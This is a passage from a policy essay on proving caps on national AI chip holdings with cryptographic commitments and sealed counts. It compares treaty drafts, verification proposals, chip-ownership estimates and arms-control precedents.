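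A declarant could also use dummy records to prove a cap with hashes alone, although the 2005 committee did not propose this. Under a cap of a million chips, the declarant would publish exactly a million hashes. Some would be hashes of a real chip's serial number and location, and the rest would be hashes of dummy records. No more than a million chips could have a valid record, and any chip that inspectors found without one would be a violation. The rival wouldn't learn the total, and a quantum computer that could calculate discrete logarithms would not break the scheme.

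The list would take only 32 megabytes, but the declarant would need to track every chip individually and make a new record whenever one moved. This may well be a better choice than Pedersen commitments if a treaty already requires a register of serial numbers, but the Pedersen version is much less work for the declarant if the treaty requires only a count for each facility.

### What AI proposals would have states count

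*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would give each party 120 days to submit a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to the agreement's technical body, including locations, types, quantities and serial numbers. Parties would have to update the register at least every 90 days and get approval for every transfer, with 14 days' notice. A broken chip would still count as working until the technical body had certified its destruction.

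The draft limits the computation in a training run but not the number of chips a state may hold, though it lets the governing council, initially the United States and China, limit the world's annual production of AI chips. The parties would submit the register unsealed, and the articles on chips don't call for a cryptographic proof of any total.

A cap proof could work for the production limit, since manufacturers could each commit to their output and jointly prove that the sum was within the limit. Sealed counts could also help much earlier, when the two powers would trust each other least. The draft describes a possible path to the full agreement that starts with limited declarations of chips. The powers could exchange sealed registers at that stage and open them once the agreement was in force, much as the 2005 committee proposed for warheads.

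*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about verifying what chips are doing. It judges that states can't yet verify rules about computations in data centres, but could after about five years of serious effort. One of its schemes combines special verification hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have checked and that can process secret information. States could also use such a facility to enforce a cap. Each would enter its counts, and the facility would report only whether the total was within the limit. However, the states would first have to build it and satisfy themselves that nobody had tampered with it, whereas each can check a Bulletproof on its own computer.

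Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests using chips with built-in mechanisms that would help show how their owners had used them. The main secrets to protect would be the data and software on the chips. Baker considers the locations of data centres a more manageable problem, because nearly all states have agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are. Baker recommends starting with a limited verification system, since all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones. Such a system could include sealed chip counts, which require no new hardware.

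No published protocol appears to apply Pedersen commitments to chip counts. The closest published works are *Provisions*, on the solvency of cryptocurrency exchanges, and Gopalakrishna's system for trading limits. All the parts of a cap proof exist and have been used, but no government is known to have tried combining them, even in an exercise.

### Whether the total is worth hiding

The main objection is that a rival already knows roughly how many chips a large owner has. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates the holdings of the biggest technology companies by dividing chip makers' sales among buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' reports and news of major purchases. It gives a median and a 5th-to-95th percentile range for each owner. The results are free to download from Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), and an intelligence agency can presumably make better estimates.

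Arms control offers some support for the objection. The National Academies committee found no persuasive security reason for the five recognised nuclear powers to keep their total numbers of warheads secret, and it is hard to see why a chip total would need more secrecy than that.

The case for secrecy is stronger for individual sites. Epoch AI's ownership figures don't show where the chips are, and its satellite-based estimates have an 80% margin of a factor of 1.4 either way. For the example's third facility, which has 240,000 chips, that is a range of about 171,000 to 336,000.

 

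Errors at different sites partly cancel in the total. If they were independent, the estimated total for all five facilities would be within about 18% of the truth 80% of the time, or between roughly 670,000 and 960,000 chips. They probably aren't fully independent, because one wrong assumption about how much power a server draws would affect every site. Still, a rival is likely to know the total better than the count at any one facility, so sealing the individual counts protects more than sealing the sum.

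These margins are also too wide for outside estimates to replace a declaration. A range of 670,000 to 960,000 fits under a cap of a million, but it wouldn't settle whether the declarant was under a cap of 900,000. The ownership figures can also count chips months before they are running, because chip makers record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler.

Epoch AI gives separate chip estimates for the largest American companies but groups Chinese companies into a single category and leaves out smuggled chips. A hidden total would therefore conceal more about China than about the United States, and American negotiators might prefer to have both totals published.

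The parties could begin with hidden totals and decide later whether to publish them, because the same sealed counts work whether a declarant opens the sum or proves only that it is under the cap. On the evidence so far, the counts for individual sites are worth sealing, and revealing the total is a reasonable concession in a negotiation.

### What the parties have to settle first

The parties first have to agree on what to count. Nuclear treaties have managed with loose definitions. START I, the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons, defines a warhead as "a unit of account used for counting". But the United States and Russia made informal pledges about shorter-range weapons in 1991 and 1992 without a formal agreement or detailed exchange of data, and some people later accused Russia of redeploying weapons, which it denied.

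Even "H100-equivalent" has more than one meaning. The draft agreement measures a chip's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or with a formula that adjusts for the number of bits. Epoch AI compares speeds in 8-bit arithmetic and uses the 16-bit speed only for chips without an 8-bit mode. A chip that matched the H100 at 16 bits but had no 8-bit mode would count as one H100 under the draft and apparently as half of one in Epoch AI's figures. The parties need a published table that gives a weight for every chip model, and a procedure for adding new models.

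States also have to decide which chips each of them should declare. American cloud companies own data centres in many countries, and AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use chips that other companies own. If one state counts the chips on its territory and another counts those its companies own, some chips will appear twice and others not at all. The rules also have to cover chips in transit and in warehouses.

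The choice of curve raises the same suspicions as the choice of hash function for warheads. Each state could name a curve, and every declarant could then file one set of commitments and proofs on each curve, with all the generators derived from an agreed text. A declarant that could break one curve would still need valid proofs on the other. Unlike a second hash, the second set of commitments and proofs adds no risk to secrecy, because Pedersen commitments hide perfectly on both curves.

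Each state should write its own verification software from a shared specification and test it on the same set of valid and invalid proofs. If two verifiers disagree about a real declaration, the states should look for a bug before they accuse anyone of cheating. They therefore need to agree in advance on who investigates and what happens to the cap in the meantime.

The nuclear treaties set a precedent for filing dates, with six months between exchanges of data, and the draft AI agreement has 90 days. The rules should set the deadline for the proof later than the date of the count, so that declarants have time to collect their figures. They also need an equivalent of the blizzard exception. A declarant that is over the cap can't produce a proof, but neither can one whose records burn in a fire or whose software fails on the last day, and the rival needs a way to tell these cases apart. One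 option is a short extension during which inspectors may open any commitment they choose.
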